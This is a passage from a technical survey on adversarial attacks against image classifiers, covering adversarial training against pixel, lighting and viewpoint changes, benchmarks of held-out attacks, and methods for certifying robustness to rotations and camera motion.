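In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had participants increase a distortion step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. The analysis used 42 attentive participants, three photographs and ten kinds of distortion.

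In a photograph of a cat, the typical participant noticed a change to 288 randomly scattered red values once each had moved by 62 steps, but needed only 37 steps when the 288 values lay around the cat's eyes. Any norm that depends only on the sizes of the changes gives both distortions the same value when the number of steps is the same, so no such norm can match both results. Participants also noticed smaller changes when the altered area was larger, at 35 steps for a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels and 12 steps for one of 101 by 101 pixels.

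Sen and colleagues also tested SSIM, the features of a deep network, and a distance based on moving pixel values from place to place, but none of them fitted people's responses. The best approximation was the 3-norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed sizes of the changes. The study measured what people notice when they can look back at the original, which is a stricter test than asking whether they would still label the image correctly. To test labeling, Sharif and colleagues recommend studies with people alongside any automatic distance.

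## Does training against one kind of attack protect against the other?

Training a classifier against small pixel changes makes it more accurate under many structured attacks, but the benefit depends on how closely the new attack resembles pixel noise. This training does little against unusual viewpoints and can make a network more vulnerable to rotation. Training on parametric attacks works well against the same kind of attack in rendered images but helps less on real photographs. There is less evidence on whether parametric training helps against pixel attacks, and a simple calculation suggests that it need not.

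### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training gives the network images that an attacker has computed against its current weights. For a parametric attack, the problem is

min over W of Σ_i max over θ in S of L( f_W( R_i(θ) ), y_i ),

where W stands for the network's weights, R_i renders object i, and S is the set of allowed parameters. In each round, the developer searches for the parameters with the highest loss, renders that image, and adjusts the weights as though the image were fixed. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies treating the image as fixed, provided that the search has found the true maximum.

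In pixel training, R_i(θ) is the photograph plus a change, so the inner search needs only the network. A search over scene parameters also needs a render at every step. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images and ten attack steps per image, one pass through the training set would take about 9 hours of rendering at nvdiffrast's 2.56 milliseconds per image and gradient. At one second, the fastest time Li's team reported for edge sampling, it would take 148 days.

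Training over viewpoints or shapes also requires 3D models to render, which labeled photographs don't include. The developer therefore has far fewer objects to train on, and the network may learn those objects instead of learning to handle changes in viewpoint or shape generally. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* reports that when Alcorn's team trained on adversarial poses, robustness improved for the objects used in training but carried over poorly to new ones.

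The inner search is often weaker too. In the earlier example, the loss has a low peak at a rotation of 8° and a high one at −20°, and an attacker who starts from the unrotated picture always climbs to 8°. The network therefore trains on that angle and never on the more harmful one. Even after training lowers the nearer peak from 0.4 to 0.01, the slope at 0° still points towards it, so an evaluator who uses the same attack will conclude that the training worked.

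### Oranges under a projector

Liu and colleagues tested whether training on images rendered under different lighting helps with real photographs. They trained a 16-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-100 in three ways: on the original images alone, with 100 added images rendered under random lighting, and with 100 added images rendered under adversarial lighting. The adversarial images showed 3D models of oranges from ten camera angles against plain grey backgrounds.

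The team made the random images by shifting each lighting coefficient by up to 0.5. They made the adversarial images by following the gradient in steps of 0.05 until the network failed or 30 steps had passed. They generated new images of both kinds in every epoch, or pass through the training set. Small lighting changes fooled the network early in training, but later attacks needed drastic changes and sometimes failed.

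The test set was 500 photographs of real oranges in a laboratory, lit by patterns from a projector. The accuracies are averages over five networks.

| Training images | Accuracy on the photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 under random light | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 under adversarial light | 65.8% |

All three kinds of network scored about 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test set, so the added images did not noticeably reduce accuracy there. Random lighting accounted for 35.8 of the 61.2 percentage points gained, and choosing the lighting adversarially added the other 25.4. The two sets may also have differed in how extreme the lighting was, because the random shifts had a fixed range while the adversarial search continued until it succeeded.

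Some of the gain may have come from something other than lighting. The added images made up less than 0.2% of the training set, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images of oranges, so they increased that class by a fifth. The added images also showed a single orange on a plain background, which is closer to a laboratory photograph than most CIFAR-100 images. A fourth group of networks, trained with 100 rendered images of oranges under ordinary light, would have measured this effect.

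Because the experiment tested only one kind of object, it also can't show what the network learned. A network that had become more likely to label any round object under strange light as an orange would score well on these photographs. Revealing that mistake would require photographs of other round objects, such as apples or balls, under the same projector. Liu's team call the experiment preliminary. It shows that training on rendered images of an object can help a classifier recognize real photographs of it, but not that the classifier is robust to lighting in general.

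### Training on bad viewpoints

Ruan and colleagues cover many more objects in *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition*. They built 1,000 synthetic objects, ten for each of 100 ImageNet classes, and held out one in ten for testing. They fitted a fast version of NeRF to each object and trained classifiers on viewpoints that cause errors, a method they call VIAT.

Their inner attack, GMVFool, extends ViewFool from one region of bad viewpoints to a mixture of 15. A full search takes 50 steps of 100 renders, or 5,000 renders per object. Repeating it for all 900 training objects in each of 60 epochs would take 270 million renders, so the team ran the full search only in the first epoch. In each later epoch, they updated the search results for one object per class, using ten steps, which reduced the total to about 10 million renders.

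This shortcut works because a region of bad viewpoints stays useful for several epochs and because the model tends to fail on objects of the same class from similar angles. Half the time, the method trains an object on viewpoints found for another object of its class, which keeps the training views varied. Each batch contains 32 ordinary photographs for every adversarial render.

The table compares VIAT with two methods that need less computation, which add renders from either common or random viewpoints to the training data. Accuracy under attack is measured on views found by GMVFool.

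| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, attacked | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Added common views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Added random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| VIAT with ViewFool | 85.66% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 82.03% |
| VIAT with GMVFool | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

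As with the oranges, random variation produced much of the gain, about half for ResNet-50 and 71% for ViT-B/16. Accuracy on photographs hardly changed, whereas training against pixel attacks usually lowers it substantially.

The results give little support for the team's claim that training with ViewFool overfits to that attack. The ResNet-50 trained with ViewFool scored 55.12% against ViewFool and 58.75% against GMVFool, so it did better against the attack it had not trained on. Training with the mixture improved accuracy by less than one point under GMVFool and by nearly five under ViewFool.

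The gains were much smaller on real images. VIAT raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 70.9% to 73.2% on videos of shoes, cameras, mugs, chairs and computers, and from 35.92% to 37.39% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual poses and backgrounds. Nobody had chosen these views to fool the network, so there was less room for improvement than on the attacked renders. But even after training on viewpoints, the network still misclassified about 63% of the ObjectNet images.

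Ruan's team also published ImageNet-V+, a benchmark of 100,000 images from adversarial viewpoints. The best of 40 existing models scored 29.37%, while ViT-B/16 with VIAT scored 75.49%. This comparison probably overstates VIAT's advantage. Like VIAT's dataset, the benchmark has 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 classes, and if they are the same objects, the VIAT network trained on 900 of them. Still, the existing models that had been trained against pixel attacks did poorly, which suggests that such training gives little protection against adversarial viewpoints.

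### Training on a list of edits

For photographs without a 3D model, Hsiung and colleagues developed generalized adversarial training, which extends adversarial training to their sequences of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation changes. They report that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it made networks robust to every attack they tested, alone or in combination, and did significantly better than training within an L-infinity limit.

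This result shows that one network can learn to resist several kinds of edit at once. It is weaker evidence about resistance to other kinds, because training and testing used the same kinds of edit.

### Why protection may carry over in one direction

The first-order formulas from the previous section suggest an asymmetry. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and J the effect of the parameters on the pixels. A pixel attacker gains ε · ‖g‖₁, so pixel training pushes ‖g‖₁ down. For a single parameter, the slope of the loss is Jᵀg, and

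|Jᵀg| ≤ (largest absolute entry of J) · ‖g‖₁.

Training against pixel attacks therefore also limits how steeply the loss changes with the parameter. For the grey picture of 10,000 pixels and the brightness slider, every entry of J is 0.5. If training lowers ‖g‖₁ from 10 to 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the slider cannot exceed 0.5, and a 10% change in brightness raises the loss by at most about 0.05.

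Training against the slider gives no such protection against pixel changes. It only has to make Jᵀg small, which can happen when the entries of g cancel rather than shrink. If half of them are +0.001 and half are −0.001, the slider has no effect, but ‖g‖₁ is still 10 and a pixel attacker gains as much as before. With k parameters, the training constrains only k combinations of the 10,000 slopes.

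The argument applies only to small changes. Pixel training flattens the loss near each photograph, but rotating an object may produce an image far outside that region. This is consistent with the poor performance of pixel-trained models on images taken from adversarial viewpoints.

### Defences that conflict

Training against one kind of attack can even make a network more vulnerable to another. Engstrom's team found that training an MNIST network against pixel attacks made it more vulnerable to rotations and shifts. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes a simple classification task in which this trade-off is unavoidable.

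Each input in their task has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀. Each of the d weak features is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Suppose p₀ is 95%, d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. A classifier that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time, while one that adds up the weak features instead is right 97.7% of the time, because their sum has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100.

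An L-infinity attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.04 cannot flip x₀, but can shift every weak feature and so move the mean of their sum from 200 to −200. An L1 attacker, whose changes can total at most 2, can flip x₀ from +1 to −1 but can shift the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

| Classifier | Error under L-infinity attack | Error under L1 attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
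| Strong feature | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.4% | 50.1% |

Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task can have an average error below 50%, the error it would get by always giving the same answer. They prove a similar result for L-infinity changes and rotations. In that version the features form a grid, and a small rotation or shift can move x₀ to any of N positions, for instance 49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels. A classifier can ignore those positions and use the weak features, but then an L-infinity attack defeats it. The average error is at least 50% minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

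Real images have many more features than this, and Tramèr and Boneh say that such simple tasks may not show what is inevitable in practice. So they also trained networks on several attacks together. One strategy computes every attack on each image and trains on the most damaging, while another trains on all of them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the most damaging attack usually made 5% to 10% more errors than networks trained and tested on a single attack. Errors increased both when the attacks used different pixel norms and when L-infinity changes were combined with rotations and shifts.

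Results were much worse on MNIST with three pixel norms. The network seemed robust to gradient attacks under all three, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%. Training had masked the gradients that the L1 and L2 attacks needed, so the inner search for adversarial examples was failing. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) adds that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks, so a more thorough search might also lower some of their other accuracies.

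A network that resists each attack separately can still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh found that a small rotation with a little pixel noise can be a stronger attack than the maximum allowed amount of either alone. Combining noise bounded by different pixel norms gave no such advantage against their CIFAR-10 networks.

### Attacks held out of training

Defenders rarely know which attack they will face, so *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that developers should not use in training. The first version had six attacks: an L1 pixel attack, a smoothed version of stAdv's warp, changes to the compressed JPEG form of an image, fog, snow, and a striped noise pattern called Gabor noise.

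For each attack, we add up the network's accuracy at six strengths, divide by the total of the best accuracies that networks trained on that attack achieved at the same strengths, and multiply by 100. A score of 50 means the network was half as accurate as the best networks trained on that attack. The table covers ResNet-50 networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and its L2 limits assume colour values from 0 to 1.

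| Training | Unaltered accuracy | L-infinity score | Average score on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training against moderate pixel attacks tripled the score on held-out attacks. Increasing the L-infinity limit from 8/255 to 16/255 then improved robustness to L-infinity attacks but reduced it against the other attacks, so a developer who measures only L-infinity robustness would choose the network that is weaker against other attacks. Training against L2 attacks gave better protection against other kinds of attack than L-infinity training did.

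Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) later revised their paper, expanding the benchmark and testing models released up to 2023. The revision's main measure is plain accuracy, averaged over eight attacks. Four are warping, JPEG, snow and Gabor noise. The other four overlay wood-like rings, overlay coloured polygons, shift colour channels in horizontal bands, or reduce parts of the image to coarse blocks. The attacker optimises the parameters of each attack with PGD.

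| Model | Unaltered | L-infinity, 4/255 | Eight held-out attacks | Warping alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 11.9% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training (4/255) | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 26.3% |
| Swin-base | 85.3% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 31.4% |
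| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 42.6% |

The scores behind the average vary widely by attack. The pixel-trained ViT-base scored 52.6% against the JPEG attack, which makes many small changes across the image, but only 8.1% against the polygons and 11.9% against the coarse blocks. Pixel training therefore protects best against attacks that resemble small, spread-out noise.

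L2 training also helps only when the attacker optimises. With random settings of the same eight attacks, the normal ResNet-50 scored 55.2% and the L2-trained one 43.2%. Most of this gap comes from the L2-trained network's lower accuracy on unaltered images, since both networks kept about three quarters of their original accuracy. The L2-trained network would therefore be the better choice against an adversary, but not for ordinary bad weather.

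People had far less trouble with these images. The majority vote of four raters was correct for 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones, although accuracy fell to 80.2% for colour shifts.

### Broader definitions of the attack

A developer can train against any change that looks small to a person, instead of listing specific attacks. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed this in 2020 as perceptual adversarial training. The attacker may make any change to the image that keeps a perceptual distance similar to LPIPS under a limit.

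Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, again holding out all eight attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | Eight held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| Perceptual | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| Perceptual, with a penalty on variable features | 69.4% | 29.5% |

Perceptual training gave only 1.2 points higher accuracy than L2 training on the held-out attacks, and 3.4 points higher on unaltered images. An additional penalty that discourages large variation in the network's high-level features improved accuracy on the held-out attacks but lowered it by 5.6 points on unaltered images.

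In 2020, Wong and Kolter instead learned the allowed changes from examples. Their method trains a generator on pairs of images, such as the same scene under two lights, and the attacker then searches over a short code that controls the generator. This removes the need to write a renderer or a formula. But the learned set covers only the kinds of variation in the pairs, so like a hand-written list it leaves out others, and nobody can tell from the code which ones.

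Training against several pixel norms can also help against other attacks. In tests by Kaufmann's team on CIFAR-10, a network trained with a noise generator that learns to cover several norms scored 51.1% on held-out attacks, compared with 39.8% for L-infinity training. It was also more accurate on unaltered images. Kang and colleagues had found on ImageNet-100 that training against more attacks did not easily improve robustness to held-out attacks, so the benefit may depend on the dataset or on how the training combines the attacks.

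### Larger models and more varied data

Several results suggest that scale and data variety narrow the gap. In tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, increasing a ConvNeXt-V2 model from 28.6 to 198 million parameters raised its held-out accuracy from 9.8% to 19.1%, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose by less than 3 points. They also report diminishing returns from size alone. The older ConvNeXt-V1 models, which lacked self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer, scored about 5 to 9 points lower at each size.

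More varied training images help pixel-trained networks too. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and other patterned images, raised held-out accuracy from 37.3% to 45.1% for a network trained at 4/255. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 89.3% to 91.4%. Training on 50 million generated images gave 51.5% held-out accuracy, compared with 41.5% for the original dataset, but the larger run also used half the L-infinity limit, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

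DINOv2, which learned from a large image collection without labels, had the best average in the table without any adversarial training, but that lead is uncertain. When Kaufmann's team attacked its pixels with a stronger set of methods, its accuracy at 4/255 fell from 15.3% to 0.0%, while that of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The benchmark's other attacks use ordinary PGD, so DINOv2's 27.7% may also be too high.

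For vision-language models, the main obstacle is compute. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that adversarial training takes 5 to 10 times as much compute as ordinary training, so earlier work only fine-tuned an already trained CLIP model for a short time. It instead uses adversarial training from the start, both when CLIP learns from web images and when LLaVA learns to follow instructions. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) finds that short fine-tuning has another problem. The model tends to overfit to the fine-tuning dataset when class labels guide the attacks, so the paper uses detailed captions to guide them instead.

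Both methods broaden the training data or text, but the attack is still a small pixel change. Web-scale pretraining without adversarial training has not made CLIP models robust to parametric attacks, as OpenCLIP's errors in the AdvDreamer tests showed.

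## What can be proved about robustness to parametric changes?

A certificate is a proof that no parameter value in a stated range changes a model's prediction on a given image. For small rotations of small photographs, researchers can certify most of the images that a suitably trained network classifies correctly. For a camera moving through a 3D scene, existing certificates cover narrow ranges or take many hours to compute, and they apply to rendered images.

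Robustness is easier to prove when there are few parameters, because an evaluator can divide their range into small pieces and handle each one separately. A range of ±30° contains 600 pieces of 0.1°, whereas halving the range of each of the 3,072 colour values in a small photograph would give 2^3,072 pieces. The proof must cover every angle within each piece, because a model that passes at two tested angles could still fail between them.

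That argument is difficult to apply to images. As a picture rotates, each pixel takes its value from a point that moves along an arc across the original. With bilinear interpolation, the value follows a curve that can have a kink wherever the point reaches a new group of four pixels. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) calls proving robustness to geometric changes an intrinsically much harder problem than proving robustness to pixel changes bounded by a norm. In 3D, a pixel's value can also jump when an object's edge crosses it.

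### Bounding every pixel

One approach is to find a lower and an upper bound for each pixel over part of the parameter's range, then work out what the network could answer for any image within those bounds. The simplest bounds are two fixed numbers per pixel, called an interval. Suppose a thin white line moves from pixel A to pixel B as a shift t goes from 0 to 1, so that A = 1 − t and B = t. Each pixel's interval runs from 0 to 1, so the proof must also cover images where both pixels are white or both are black, which no shift produces. Linear bounds keep t in the formula, so A + B stays equal to 1.

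*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepG, a system that computes linear bounds. The paper illustrates it with one pixel of a handwritten digit that rotates by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 radians (45°).

1. DeepG samples some angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's brightness is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program finds the line that fits most closely below these points, 1.07 − 0.90φ.
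2. The true curve may dip below the line between samples, so DeepG bounds the largest dip. If the dip is 0.03 at the centre of an interval 0.1 radians wide, and its slope never exceeds 2, it is at most 0.03 + 2 · 0.05 = 0.13 anywhere in the interval. Halving the interval halves the second term, and DeepG keeps dividing the intervals with the highest bounds. In the digit example it finds a dip of 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
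3. DeepG lowers the line by the sum of these, 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is below the curve at every angle.

The same steps give an upper line. A program called DeepPoly then propagates the bounds for all the pixels through the network, layer by layer. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

The table shows some of the results. For each dataset, the team took 100 test images and discarded those the network misclassified even before they were changed. The last three columns give shares of the remaining images. The random attack tried 100 settings per image.

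| Dataset and allowed changes | Accuracy | Random attack succeeded | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 99.1% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shifts of ±2 pixels in both directions | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling ±20% | 91.4% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
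| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 71.2% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 68.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

For CIFAR-10 rotations, 87.8% of the correctly classified images is about 63% of all images. In the third row, the random attack found no errors, but DeepG certified only 34% of the images. The other 66% may contain rare failures, or the bounds may have been too loose to rule them out.

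The share of images that can be certified also depends on how the network was trained. For the MNIST shifts, DeepG certified 12.0% of images for a normally trained network, 46.5% after training on random shifts, 20.2% after PGD training against pixel changes, and 77.0% after both. PGD training helps because the gap between the lower and upper bounds acts like pixel noise that the network has to tolerate.

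Computing the bounds takes much less time than checking the network. On a residual network with 312,000 neurons and 83.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Balunović's team certified 91.1% of images for rotations of ±2°. Computing the bounds took about 25 seconds and checking the network took 528 seconds per image. For a network with 558,000 neurons, the check took 1,652 seconds.

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra et al., 2019) presents Semantify-NN, which places extra layers in front of the classifier. These layers turn a parameter into an image, so the parameter becomes the network's input and an existing verifier can handle the combined network. For example, a brightness layer adds the same number θ to every pixel. This step is linear, so a verifier can represent it exactly. A rotation layer is nonlinear, so its output needs bounds, as in DeepG.

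In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), engineers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, present Super-DeepG. It improves the linear bounds and runs on graphics cards. They report that it is more precise and faster than earlier tools.

### Voting over random settings

A second approach, randomised smoothing, treats the network as a black box. It applies random settings to the image, classifies each result, and returns the most common answer. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted it from pixel noise to parameters. Let ψ_β be a transformation with parameter β, and let f be the original network. The new classifier is

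g(x) = the label c with the highest probability that f(ψ_β(x)) = c, with β drawn from N(0, σ²).

Suppose that the parameters add under composition, so that applying γ and then β is the same as applying β + γ. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the most common label, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. Then g gives the same answer for every change γ of size up to

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

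where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. For an ideal rotation with noise of σ = 10°, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28, so

r = 5° · (1.28 + 1.28) = 12.8°.

This number comes from the worst case, which is the most fragile network that still gives the right answer 90% of the time. That network is right for every angle below 12.8° and wrong for every angle above it. An attacker who rotates the image by γ moves the centre of the bell curve from 0° to γ. At γ = 12.8°, half of the curve lies on the wrong side, and the vote is tied.

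An evaluator has to estimate p_A by sampling. If 930 of 1,000 random rotations give the right label, p_A is at least 0.90 with 99.9% confidence. The certified radius grows slowly with the number of samples. If every sample gets the right label, 1,000 samples give a radius of 24.6° at the same confidence, and 100,000 give about 38°. More noise also increases the radius, but only if the network still classifies the more strongly rotated images correctly.

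The guarantee holds at a stated confidence and applies to the vote, so a developer has to deploy the vote instead of the original network. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses. It notes that existing methods keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1% but need thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image.

### Two rotations are not one rotation

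The formula does not apply directly to real image rotations, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. For example, shifting the row of pixels (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) right by half a pixel with linear interpolation gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Shifting it back gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0). The two shifts add up to zero, but the white pixel is now blurred, and the L2 distance from the original row is about 0.61.

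Fischer's team bounds this interpolation error by a number E in the L2 norm. They smooth a classifier with pixel noise so that its answer does not change under any pixel change of size E or less, then smooth this inner classifier again over the angle. If the inner and outer votes each use 1,000 samples, a certificate takes a million network runs. The inner classifier may fail with probability ρ, which the formula subtracts from p_A and adds to p_B. In the example, ρ = 0.01 reduces the radius from 12.8° to 12.3°.

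Interpolation causes another problem when the defender receives only the attacked image. With pixel norms, a certificate around the attacked image also covers the original, because the original lies within the same distance. A certificate for rotations may not cover the original, because rotating the attacked image back does not restore it. One method from Fischer and colleagues bounds every original that could have produced the received image. Another estimates E from training images, so its guarantee holds only with some probability for a new image. They report certified robustness to rotations of ±30° for 50% of inputs on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet.

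In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2020) separate transformations by how they compose. For some, including brightness, contrast, translation and Gaussian blur, applying the transformation twice is equivalent to applying it once with a different parameter value. The researchers also match the noise to the transformation. For example, the amount of Gaussian blur cannot be negative, and they find that exponentially distributed noise gives better certificates for it than normally distributed noise.

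For rotation and scaling, TSS samples closely spaced settings across the range and proves that no setting between them changes the prediction. Suppose that rotating a picture changes it by at most 10 in the L2 norm per degree. If the sampled angles are 0.01° apart, every angle is within 0.005° of a sample, and its image is within 0.05 of the sampled image. If smoothing with pixel noise certifies a radius of at least 0.05 around every sampled image, no angle in the range can change the prediction. A range of ±30° needs 6,001 such certificates, so TSS draws the noise samples progressively to save time.

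TSS reached 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations within ±30°. Engstrom's undefended ImageNet network had a similar 31.42% accuracy under a grid search over rotations and shifts. A more thorough search could lower Engstrom's figure, but no rotation within ±30° can lower the certified one, apart from the small chance of a false certificate.

Other transformations are harder to certify. *GSmooth* (2022) reports results similar to those of TSS for Gaussian blur and translation, but lower certified accuracy for pixelation and other kinds of blur. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) finds that resizing and restoring CIFAR-10 images produces an interpolation error too large for Gaussian smoothing to handle with satisfactory accuracy.

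### Moving the camera

A photograph does not contain what a moving camera would reveal, so a certificate for camera motion requires a model of the scene. Smoothing over camera positions requires a new projection of the scene for each random position. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness Against Camera Motion Perturbations*, reduce the number of projections by smoothing over pixels instead. They report about 80% certified accuracy using 30% of the projected frames.

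Deterministic proofs avoid false certificates but cover only tiny movements. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* divides the camera's range of motion into small intervals and uses linear programming to bound each pixel of images projected from a dense cloud of 3D points. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* includes a related benchmark, MetaRoom, with indoor objects from 20 classes and images of 32 by 56 pixels. Its example ranges are a movement of 0.01 millimetres and a rotation of 0.00025°. Verification is probably difficult partly because each pixel shows the nearest point in the cloud and can switch abruptly to another as the camera moves.

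Larger movements are manageable when the scene is flat, because a flat surface cannot hide parts of itself. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) assumes such a scene, so a formula called a homography can turn one camera view into another. The paper tests a network that detects, for a pilot, whether the runway is visible. The proof succeeded for 16% of test images when the camera could move by 10 cm, and for 1% when it could rotate by 1°. The network had not been trained for robustness, and a failed proof doesn't necessarily mean that the network fails on that image.

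### Bounding a rendered scene

*Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the bounding approach to NeRF and 3D Gaussian splatting. It starts with a range of camera positions and carries linear bounds through each step of the renderer. This gives lower and upper bounds for every pixel, which it passes to the network verifier CROWN.

Sorting the blobs by depth is one of the difficult steps. Suppose two white blobs have opacities of 0.8 and 0.5 and depths of x and x + 1, where x ranges from −1 to 1. The second blob is always behind the first, so the brightness is 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.9. But the depth ranges, −1 to 1 and 0 to 2, overlap, so a method that bounds each depth independently has to allow for either order and even for combinations that match neither. Its bounds on the brightness are 0.6 and 1.2, and 1.2 is brighter than white. Ji's team replace the sort with a comparison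 of each pair of blobs. The two depths always differ by 1, so both bounds become exactly 0.9.

One experiment tested a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 while the camera circled an object at a fixed distance and height. The circle was divided into equal pieces, each to be certified separately. The table compares the share of pieces in which sampled images were classified correctly with the share that could be certified.

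| Object and renderer | Pieces | Correct in sampling | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, Gaussian splatting | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19.0 hours |
| Car, Gaussian splatting | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 14.7 hours |
| Truck, Gaussian splatting | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16.1 hours |
| Aeroplane, NeRF | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 hours |
| Car, NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2.0 hours |

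These certificates cover a full circle, far more than the MetaRoom ranges, but only one parameter varies. In the Gaussian scenes, each piece of the circle is less than 0.006° wide. If the camera's height also varied and its range had to be split into 1,000 pieces, certifying the aeroplane would take more than two years on the same hardware.

The pieces are small partly because the bounds loosen quickly. With Gaussian splatting, a 5.7° turn of the camera around a Lego model gave lower and upper bounds that were 0.51 apart on average, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. Sampled images spanned only 0.22. For some pixels the bounds allowed every colour. The paper's abstract gives an over-approximation error of up to 3%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The method also does not track correlations between neighbouring pixels, so the verifier has to cover images that no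 camera position would produce.

Ji and colleagues also certified an object detector and a network that estimates position. For a truck in a Gaussian scene, as the camera moved along a 1-metre range, they certified the detector on 42.4% of pieces, compared with 47.2% correct in sampling. They also bounded the images produced by changing the hue of a scene or the position and opacity of some blobs, but did not report certified predictions for these changes. Their results therefore do not certify robustness to the attacks on shape and material described earlier.

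### Parameter certificates and pixel certificates

The two kinds of certificate cover different changes even when the formula is the same. For a 32 by 32 colour image, noise of σ = 0.1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.128. If the noise was a random brightness added to the whole image, the certificate covers any brightness change up to 0.128, or 33 of the 255 steps, provided that no pixel reaches black or white. If the noise was independent for each colour value, 0.128 limits the L2 norm of the whole change, so a uniform brightness change must stay below 0.128/√3,072 ≈ 0.0023, about 0.6 of a step. However, the pixel certificate covers every pattern within that L2 limit, including faint noise that the brightness certificate does not cover.

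Pixel certificates also work on larger networks, and *LipNeXt* extends deterministic certificates to models with a billion parameters. A pixel certificate can be computed without a scene, whereas a camera certificate has to be recomputed for each object and background.

Either proof is useful only if the correct label stays the same throughout the allowed set. This condition failed for the certified digit classifier that Tramèr's team studied.

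### From the renderer to the camera

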